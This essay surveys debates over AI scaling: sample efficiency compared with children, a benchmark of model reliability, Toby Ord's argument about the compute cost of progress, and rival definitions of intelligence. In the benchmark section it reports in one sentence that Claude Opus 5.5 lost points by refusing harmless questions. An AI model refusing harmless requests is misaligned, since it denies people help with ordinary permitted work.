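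One reason developers freeze the weights is that updating a model's whole network on one new example tends to damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The coding tool Cursor avoids this by updating its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users, but then no single user can teach the model anything particular. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random settings, which further training would use or discard.

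Models do adapt within a task by drawing on what they have already read and written. Patel raised this point, but Sutton was not persuaded, because nothing lasts in the network afterwards. They disagree partly about the meaning of "learning". The practical question is how much a model can pick up this way and how long it can keep it.

Sutton and Marcus disagree about the remedy, and at most one of them is likely to be right. Marcus wants explicit symbols and structure, which comes close to what *The Bitter Lesson* warns against, while Sutton wants methods that can use even more computation than language models do. Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They improved by using enormous computation to learn from the internet, but he expects the internet's finite size to hold them back.

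### What a child hears

Several of these arguments rely on a comparison with children, who learn to speak from very little language. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a polemical web page by a parent of two, calculates an upper limit of 105 million words for a child who hears 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, for four years. By the page's own guess, the true number is probably ten to a hundred times lower, between 1 and 10 million.

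Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If we count each token as a word, which is close enough for this comparison, that is about 140,000 times the upper limit. A child listening at the same generous rate would need about 570,000 years to hear it all.

One reply is that children also see, touch and move, and Sutton insists that people learn from all their sensations. A rough calculation supports this reply. At about four bytes of text per token, 15 trillion tokens is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 63 million waking seconds, so the senses would have matched Llama 3's text if they delivered roughly one megabyte a second, about the rate of a good video stream. Much of that would be repetitive, since a living room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk. But the ratio of 140,000 compares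 only words, so it can't measure the whole difference in experience.

Another reply is that evolution did the pretraining. Sutskever takes this seriously for vision, hearing and movement. To LeCun's point that people learn to drive in about ten hours, he answers that a five-year-old can already recognize cars well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

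*AI Learning Efficiency* responds by comparing the size of the genome with that of a language model. The genome holds about 700 megabytes of raw information, which has to specify the whole body, while the parameters of the small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 take up about 12 gigabytes. Genes also don't vary with the language a child will speak. This rules out an inherited library of text, but not an inherited method of learning, which the page describes as more likely. Such a method could be quite short, since the code that defines and trains a transformer fits easily in a megabyte.

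If that is right, the critics have a good point, because children would have a learning method that models lack, and scaling by definition does not change the method. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, but nobody has shown that continuing this trend would let models learn from nearly as little data as a child does.

A model that needs many examples to learn may still become generally capable, since training on 15 trillion tokens may teach it a great deal. *AI Learning Efficiency* avoids this objection by defining general intelligence to include the capacity to learn, much as François Chollet's definition does. Without such a definition, poor sample efficiency is mainly a handicap where examples are scarce, such as in a new field or in one person's job.

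### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure a failure rate, which anecdotes about bicycles and bugs don't give. The researchers, all at Google, started from blunders that had spread on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

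The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question with different names, wording or layout, and kept only those that a model got wrong. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three solved. After further checks for ambiguity, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four. A little over half include an image.

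Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues report the usual score, accuracy on a single try, and a much stricter one. Under the stricter rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers without a miss.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
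| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% under the stricter rule. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap to unreliability. They argue that models rarely lack the ability but often fail to use it consistently, because almost every model solved at least one question in nearly every family.

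That reading fits the weaker models better than the best one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a model with its accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors are concentrated. Giving it four tries instead of one raises its score by only a tenth of a point, so there are about a dozen questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

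Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged a position, direction or path in the picture, or miscounted objects, and many answers were off by just one. Longer reasoning barely reduced these errors. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A plausible explanation is that reasoning can't recover a detail that the model failed to take in from the image.

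Marcus would find the text errors more telling. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Critics have long said that models match patterns instead of reading the question, and some models did that here. But these errors made up less than 1% of all answers, even though researchers had picked the questions because they trip up models.

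People also do less well on the exam than its name suggests. They got 90.8% of the surviving original questions right on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues attributed every miss to human slips. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on the full set, even though the selection favored people over models. Nobody ran the stricter test on people, but if their errors fell at random, they would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five.

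The results show that people and models find different things easy, but not that people are more reliable at easy questions than the best models. On the wider set of candidate questions, people did best at vision and worst at mathematical and symbolic tasks, and models did the reverse. The kinds of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64).

The failure rate seems to fall as models improve. Within each company, the larger models are generally more reliable, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 5.5, which lost several points by refusing harmless questions. Claude Fable's strict score rose from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gain came from scale, but a deep structural fault should have been harder to reduce. Vision errors have been more persistent so far.

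### The critics in late 2026

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He was most pleased that, when playing the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote itself a compact symbolic record of each game, noting the state of the level and what each control did. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found this "extraordinarily" vindicating.

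Marcus's claim is about half justified. One of the strongest systems in the world does use symbolic models, as he said it would have to. But he also said that the industry's standard methods would not solve the core problems, and Astra's records look like something a neural network learned to write during training. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, so the question remains open.

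Marcus's doubts have narrowed since 2022. He now calls the robustness of this new ability the key question, and he expects Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He rejects the suggestion by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that it amounts to general intelligence. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them. He calls his whole assessment very tentative.

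Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have also long doubted that scaling alone would produce general intelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) nevertheless expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They plan to test AI agents on open-ended AI research regularly as models improve. In the first trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents had produced.

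One round of rejected papers is weak evidence of a large gap between models' abilities on different kinds of task. Such a gap can widen even while models improve at both kinds, if they improve faster at one. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and nobody has yet written a program that can reliably tell a good research idea from a dull one.

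## The view that scaling works but at a very high price

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling works but objects to its cost. He agrees that models have improved remarkably fast and that much of the improvement came from scaling. But he thinks the scaling laws, which persuaded companies to spend so heavily, are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He means the cost of improving the best system, which is separate from the cost of answering an easy question.

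### The twentieth power

In the 2020 scaling law, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is compute, so ten times the compute cuts it by only about 11%. Ord asks what it would take to halve the loss. He defines accuracy, a, as one divided by the loss, so that half the loss counts as twice the accuracy, and rearranges the law:

C = k × a^20

Here k is a constant, and 20 is one divided by 0.05. Doubling the accuracy multiplies the compute by 2^20, which is about a million. The same division gives exponents of about 11 for training text and 13 for parameters, so doubling the accuracy takes roughly 2,000 times the text or 8,000 times the parameters, if nothing else limits the model.

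The original graph of loss against compute supports this view. Loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. This is easy to miss because both axes are logarithmic and stop where the data stop, so any power law would run from corner to corner. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that developers have already achieved one such halving, that the next would take another million times as much compute, and that at the one after that "probably it's game over".

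Ord compares this with brute force, the method of trying every possible solution in turn. His main example is a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, rises by roughly the same amount each time the compute is multiplied by the same factor. Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a method is impractical for the problem. The scaling law for loss is a little less demanding, since a twentieth power grows more slowly than an exponential. But computer scientists rarely encounter powers above 3, and would rarely call a problem with a power of 20 manageable.

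The GPT series followed the same pattern. By Ord's figures, GPT-2 took 4 × 10^21 operations to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, so each new model took about 70 times as many as the last. People could easily see the improvement each time, but they would expect an improvement from 70 times the resources in any other part of life.

The comparison with brute force fits the growth in compute better than it fits the models. A test score can't go above 100%, so it must eventually show diminishing returns, whatever produces it. In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads the o1 chart as a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute per answer. The odds of a correct answer therefore rise from about 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold improvement. Measured in odds, returns still diminish, but they no longer look like those of a program that tries every possibility.

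### What a percentage of loss is worth

The figure of a million has a similar weakness, because Ord measures progress by the total loss, which includes E in the Chinchilla formula, the unpredictability that no model can remove. With the C4 constants used earlier, E makes up 1.87 of Chinchilla's loss of 2.02, and scaling can reduce only the remaining 0.155.

If a developer uses ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and text, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. Each of the two reducible terms then shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.353, or about 1.5.

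| Measure | Chinchilla's size and text | Ten times the compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.6% |
| Perplexity (e^loss) | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5% |
| Reducible loss | 0.155 | 0.104 | 33% |

The percentages depend on the text. The constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, for DeepMind's own training text, give falls of 3.7% in total loss and 29% in reducible loss. Either way, the same improvement looks about ten times as large when measured against reducible loss as against total loss.

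Total loss is a strange measure of accuracy at this level, because even a perfect predictor would score 1.87. On Ord's definition, that predictor would be only about 8% more accurate than Chinchilla, so no amount of compute could double Chinchilla's accuracy. A curve approaching a minimum above zero has to bend away from a power law, but Ord takes the bend in the Chinchilla curve as a sign of even worse scaling. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a million times.

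Probably neither number measures intelligence. Total loss includes errors on things that nobody could predict, such as the name of a stranger in a news story. Reducible loss leaves these out, but it depends on E, which is estimated by fitting a curve, and it still mixes difficult inferences with obscure facts and punctuation habits.

A model with lower loss can still be less capable. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, tabulates Anthropic's figures, in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

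Nobody can use Ord's figure of a million to calculate how much compute intelligence requires. His general argument still holds on both measures, since each further halving of the reducible loss requires 50 times as much compute.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In October 2025 Ord applied the same test to the methods that companies had turned to after GPT-4. The o1 chart plots compute spent on reinforcement learning and compute spent on each answer in separate panels. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both seem to cover a hundredfold range. Over that range, longer answers raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it. A chart from the o3 launch is roughly consistent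 with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

The returns are poor partly because reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas a simple reward shows only whether a whole answer, perhaps thousands of tokens long, was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

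Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had been doing so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one between GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. For xAI's Grok 4, which seemed to have reached the point of equal cost, that would mean using a million data centers the size of the original, which held 200,000 chips.

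That would leave longer answers as the main way to use more compute. Ord sees longer answers as giving a model more time, not making it more intelligent, and the user pays for the extra time with every answer. He concluded that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but advised treating Ord's figure of 10,000 cautiously, because the figure comes from slopes read off a few points on unlabeled axes and because OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, a better training algorithm had more than twice the slope of a common one.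 Doubling the slope would be enough to reduce Ord's 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI added that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five to ten times a year, so a high price per answer may not last.

Ord has also examined agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR measures agents by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months, which amounts to roughly 4,000-fold growth over seven years. Progress on this measure is exponential, unlike progress on loss. But Ord notes in *The Scaling Series* that the models' parameter counts also grew about 4,000-fold over those years, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, each task therefore takes about 400 million times as much computation. The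 cost in money has grown far less because chips and methods have improved, and Ord claims only that it has plausibly been rising exponentially too.

One reply is that larger tasks take more work. According to *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an agent's cost can stay constant as a share of what a person would charge, even as the total rises, because the person would also need longer. Ord granted in February 2026 that the data for this were even better than the post suggested. For some models, task length grew as roughly the fifth power of compute, at least until returns became poor at the high end. The rising cost of running agents is therefore weaker evidence of inefficiency than the scaling laws are.

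### Progress per year and progress per unit of resource

Ord resolves the paradox by separating two rates. Progress per year is how much the best systems improve in a year, regardless of the resources used. Progress per unit of resource is how much they improve for each dollar or computing operation. *The Scaling Paradox* describes the first as impressive and the second as poor and probably getting worse.

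The figures in the Forethought essay show how both can be true. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, together equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes only about five and a half years, during which the compute actually used grows about 2,300-fold. The loss would halve quickly, but costs would soar. Ord counts the rapid construction of data centers as part of the cost, however impressive it is as engineering.

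Progress per year has sped up since the early GPT models. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. But in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion from February 2026, Ord wrote that pretraining was yielding smaller gains and that reinforcement learning and longer answers soon would too. He expected scaling's contribution to progress to roughly halve, and progress to slow appreciably in 2027 or later. He allowed that a new way of using compute might arrive in time to prevent the slowdown.

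That same month, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pretraining was clearly still improving models, at least at OpenAI.

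However, more compute may not be the explanation. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer. That is under five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, whereas another 70-fold increase would have taken about 1.4 × 10^27 operations.

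If Anthropic's experience is typical, Ord was right to doubt that companies could keep making progress through ever larger training runs, but too pessimistic in judging that progress per unit of resource was probably getting worse. He had dismissed better methods on the grounds that they only lower the constant k and leave the power of 20 unchanged. But a constant that keeps falling threefold or more every year can matter more than the power. However, McCandlish's figure covers single training runs and excludes the experiments that led to them and the compute used to generate answers. It also concerns a different company from the one whose loss fell so sharply.

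### Whether the price is worth paying

Scaling can be profitable even when a large increase in spending improves accuracy only slightly. Ord thinks this explains why people such as Ilya Sutskever and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found the scaling laws so exciting. In 2020 the largest training runs cost a tiny fraction of what a big company could afford. Even a system that cost thousands of times more might be worth the money if it could do over half of all human work, or bring forward centuries of scientific advances. And if each model earned enough to pay for the next, a company could keep scaling until it ran short of power, chips or text.

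The value of a better system may also grow faster than its cost. A correct proof is worth far more than one with a single false step, so a small gain in reliability can add a lot of value. If returns grow faster than spending, the sensible strategy is to spend as much as possible, and Ord notes that this would explain why a few companies do so.

OpenAI has offered some evidence for this in two charts, which show its compute and its revenue each roughly tripling every year. Ord accepts the numbers but doubts that the compute caused the revenue. If it did, revenue rose almost exactly in proportion to compute even as training methods and the market changed, although loss improves only with compute to the power 0.05. He finds it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. The charts fit either explanation, so they don't show that ten times the compute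 would have brought in ten times the money.

Ord also argues that much more efficient ways of learning must be possible, because people reach general intelligence without reading the entire internet. That comparison is mainly about data, and a method that needed fewer examples might still need a great deal of calculation for each one. But if someone found a method with much better returns, the data centers built for the present one could already run it. Ord expects that this could cause a sudden jump in ability, which makes the inefficiency of today's models a poor reason to expect slow progress.

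## Whether efficiency is part of intelligence

Ord shows that better models have taken enormous amounts of computation. If the definition of intelligence includes using few resources, this counts against the models' intelligence as well as their economics. The critics' first premise, that progress means more intelligence rather than more resources, depends on the same definition.

Researchers don't agree on a definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that when an everyday concept is inexact, it makes little sense to ask whether a definition is right or wrong, but we can ask whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. This section compares definitions by which kinds of waste lower a system's score.

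### Success in every environment

The most ambitious definition ignores computation altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds with observations and rewards, such as a game, an exam or a maze. Their formula is:

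Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π.
- Σ adds up the results for every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards total no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^−K(μ) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

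An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute K in general, so Υ can serve as a definition of intelligence but not as a test.

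The formula gives a low score to a system that excels at only one task. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess, ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of the rewards each action earned after each observation. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in any other environment. The crude learner earns at least some reward in many simple environments.

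Legg and Hutter quote several definitions of intelligence that mention resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* adds Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition, which is the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities.

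Legg and Hutter consider adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to include them. If someone invented vastly more powerful computers, it would be odd to deny that the machines running on them were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

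The rat is a good example, but it concerns the size of the hardware, and people seem to judge time differently. If one student solves a problem in a minute and another needs a day, most people would call the quicker one more intelligent without considering how much energy each used. A time limit would also add something to the formula. Because the agent and the environment take turns, an agent could think for a century before each move without losing any reward, which a driver approaching a junction can't do. Adding deadlines would lower a slow agent's score but still wouldn't account for its electricity use.

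The formula does count one kind of efficiency. An agent that needs many tries to learn an environment misses rewards in the meantime, so fast learners score higher. Legg and Hutter call this being "data efficient". They also think AI research should look for the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they treat this as separate from intelligence itself.

Under Pei Wang's definition, a task tests intelligence only if the system has insufficient knowledge and resources for it. Adding 2 and 3 therefore doesn't test a large model's intelligence, because the model has far more knowledge and computing power than the sum requires. An open problem in mathematics does test it, because even a data center can't try every possible approach.

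### Grades of performance and breadth

Google DeepMind uses grades instead of a formula. Its "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, has two scales, performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system is better than everyone. Systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the grade below "Competent".

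As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Morris and colleagues focus on what a system can do rather than the process behind it. They include learning new skills among the tasks a general system must perform. They recognize only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticized this and proposed five degrees instead.

DeepMind's newer framework still emphasizes results. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). They propose to test a system on each faculty and report what percentage of a representative group of adults it outperforms. They would also record how fast it responds, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But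 they don't count speed as one of the ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under this rule, QwQ and a calculator that handled its sums would count as one system, and the waste on 2 plus 3 would disappear.

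### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given enough data, the table can master any video game, but it can barely generalize, and nobody learns from its success how to build a flexible system.

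He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For each task in some chosen range, the score is roughly skill times the difficulty of generalizing, divided by prior knowledge plus experience. The full version is an average over tasks of:

ω × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E)

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach, and ω is the value people place on reaching it.
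- Σ p adds up the courses of training that bring the system to that level, each multiplied by its probability, so a learner that only sometimes succeeds scores less.
- G, the difficulty of generalizing, is the share of the shortest solution that is still missing after combining the untrained system with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
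- E, for experience, is the relevant and new information it receives during training, also measured against the length of the solution.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 200 of them, so P = 0.2. Its training examples supply another 300, so E = 0.3, and it has to work out the remaining 500, so G = 0.5. The fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner has to see the same examples ten times before it absorbs any of them. The information counts as new every time, so E rises to 3 and the fraction falls to 0.5 / 3.2, about 0.16. Both end up with the same skill, but the fast learner counts as about six times as intelligent on this task.

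In Chollet's scheme, intelligence belongs to whatever does the learning. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, while the finished network is only a "skill program". Language models are hard to classify this way because they are finished products of training but can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. If the training algorithm is treated as the learner, the training text should count as experience, but if the finished model is, what it knows should count as priors.

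Either way, the penalty for large models is smaller than their critics might expect. E excludes irrelevant information, so of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, only those relevant to a given task would count. P also excludes irrelevant knowledge, and Chollet notes that the measure "only minimally penalizes large systems" for having it.

The mathematics is less solid than it looks, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that ratios such as G are very sensitive to this. In one language the two lengths in the ratio might be 1 and 100, which gives 0.01. In another language that adds a million to both, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Gurevich still likes the informal idea and thinks it hardly needs the formula. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the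 one true definition.

### Electricity and chips

The formula for Chollet's measure contains no term for compute, time or energy. The word "efficiency" makes it easy to assume otherwise, and even Gurevich lists using less compute among the aspects of efficiency in learning a skill. Chollet discusses these quantities separately, as terms other researchers could add for special purposes, such as when data is plentiful but running the finished program takes a lot of computation. He left them out because he thought information efficiency was the most useful kind for AI research to pursue.

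The omission has strange results in extreme cases. A program with almost no built-in knowledge could weigh every possible explanation of a handful of examples, however long that took. It would learn as much as possible from very little experience, so it should score extremely well, even if it used a galaxy's worth of power on each puzzle. Similarly, the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future, and that no real computer could run.

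Chollet's definition gives critics a good argument about how many examples a model needs to learn a skill, but no argument about how many tokens it uses to add 2 and 3.

### Three machines with the same score

A test on adding two whole numbers between 0 and 999 has a million possible questions. Three hypothetical machines answer all of them correctly. The first is a table of all million answers. The second is a large language model trained on trillions of tokens. The third is a small program that started with no arithmetic and learned the rule from 20 examples.

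| Definition | Lookup table | Large model | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Last | First or second | First or second |
| Levels of AGI | Narrow | General, so first | Narrow until it has learned much more |
| Chollet | Last, close to zero | Probably second | First |
| Pei Wang | Last, since it never adapts | Probably second | First |

Either the large model or the fast learner could score higher under Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula gives the most weight to simple, abstract environments, where knowing a lot about human affairs helps little. The fast learner may beat the large model if it can learn from almost any kind of feedback, but it will lose badly if it is only good at spotting rules in arithmetic. Legg and Hutter suspect that even people might not score very highly, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

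Chollet's measure barely distinguishes the large model from the table on this test. Both start with the answers or the rule, so neither has anything left to generalize, and G is close to zero for both. The measure distinguishes them only on tasks new to both, which is why Chollet built his ARC tests from unfamiliar puzzles.

None of the four definitions ranks the table first, but a big enough table would be a problem for them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that held a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation. It would pass as a person, yet it seems it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that a table could count as intelligent. If an agent really succeeds in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

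A lookup table with a separate answer to every 20-word string could not fit in a data center. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 such strings, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A model that handles new questions across many subjects must therefore represent the answers more compactly, so breadth guarantees some efficiency, though not necessarily anywhere near a person's.

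Disagreements about whether general intelligence has arrived are often of this kind. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities, rather than giving different estimates of the same one. He applied them to the claim that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on performance and failed under the one based on acquiring skills. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, so this is one careful reader's judgment, but the three machines support the same conclusion.

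### When computation is free

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives a more direct argument for including time. It considers tasks where a machine can check any proposed answer, such as finding a proof or writing a program that passes a set of tests. In principle, a system can do these tasks without learning anything, by generating every possible answer in turn until one passes. This always succeeds eventually, but the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

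Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal solver, a single program that can solve any such task, takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialized program for the task, where ℓ is the length of the specialized program in bits. For a 100-bit program, this limit is about 10^30.

Learning makes the search for a solution faster. A system that has seen many solutions can give short names to the parts that recur, as mathematicians do with theorems. A new solution that uses those parts then has a shorter description, and each bit removed from the description halves the search time. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data shares with the solution, so ten bits of shared information allow a search about a thousand times faster.

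A system also needs to have learned less when it may use more steps. Suppose that finding a solution by brute force takes 2^60 steps. A system limited to 2^20 steps, about a million, must have learned at least 40 bits of information relevant to the solution. With 2^50 steps it needs only 10 bits, and with 2^60 it needs none, so a perfect score at that point isn't evidence that the system has learned anything. Achille and Soatto call such a system a savant. In their chess example, an exhaustive search through all possible moves would find the best one without any training.

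Achille and Soatto conclude that graphs of accuracy against model size can mislead people about progress, and that developers should measure success per unit of time or compute. In their view, an agent that tries everything using unlimited computation has no insight at all, although Legg and Hutter would rank it as the most intelligent agent possible.

Real models are far from being savants when answers are long. If each of 1,000 tokens could be any of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible answers, and picking one out takes roughly 15,600 bits. A computing budget of 10^26 steps can replace only 86 of those bits, and a budget a hundred times larger can replace fewer than seven more. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because many wordings of an answer may be acceptable and a proof checker can approve one step at a time. But the gap is so large that a system that finds long proofs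 on a realistic computing budget must have learned a great deal about how proofs work.

The theorem therefore helps both the scaling view and its critics. AI systems solved open problems in 2026 in limited time, which is strong evidence of learning. The worry about savants applies more to puzzles with short answers that a machine can check, because a system can make millions of guesses. Achille and Soatto also restrict their results to tasks with a reliable checker, and say that most real problems also require ordinary learning.

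Achille and Soatto's argument is also compatible with large models. They expect systems to save time by storing more, with extra parameters, ready-made routines and tools, so that a common calculation takes one step instead of thousands of tokens. By this standard, a big model that answers immediately may be better than a smaller one that reasons at length, as the comparison of Llama-3.3-70B with QwQ suggested.

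### Dividing ability by compute

A critic could go further and define intelligence as ability divided by computation. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If ability grows this way, going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations raises it by 4% but cuts the ratio of ability to computation by about 90%. Under the critic's definition, every larger model would then be a step backward, no matter what it could do.

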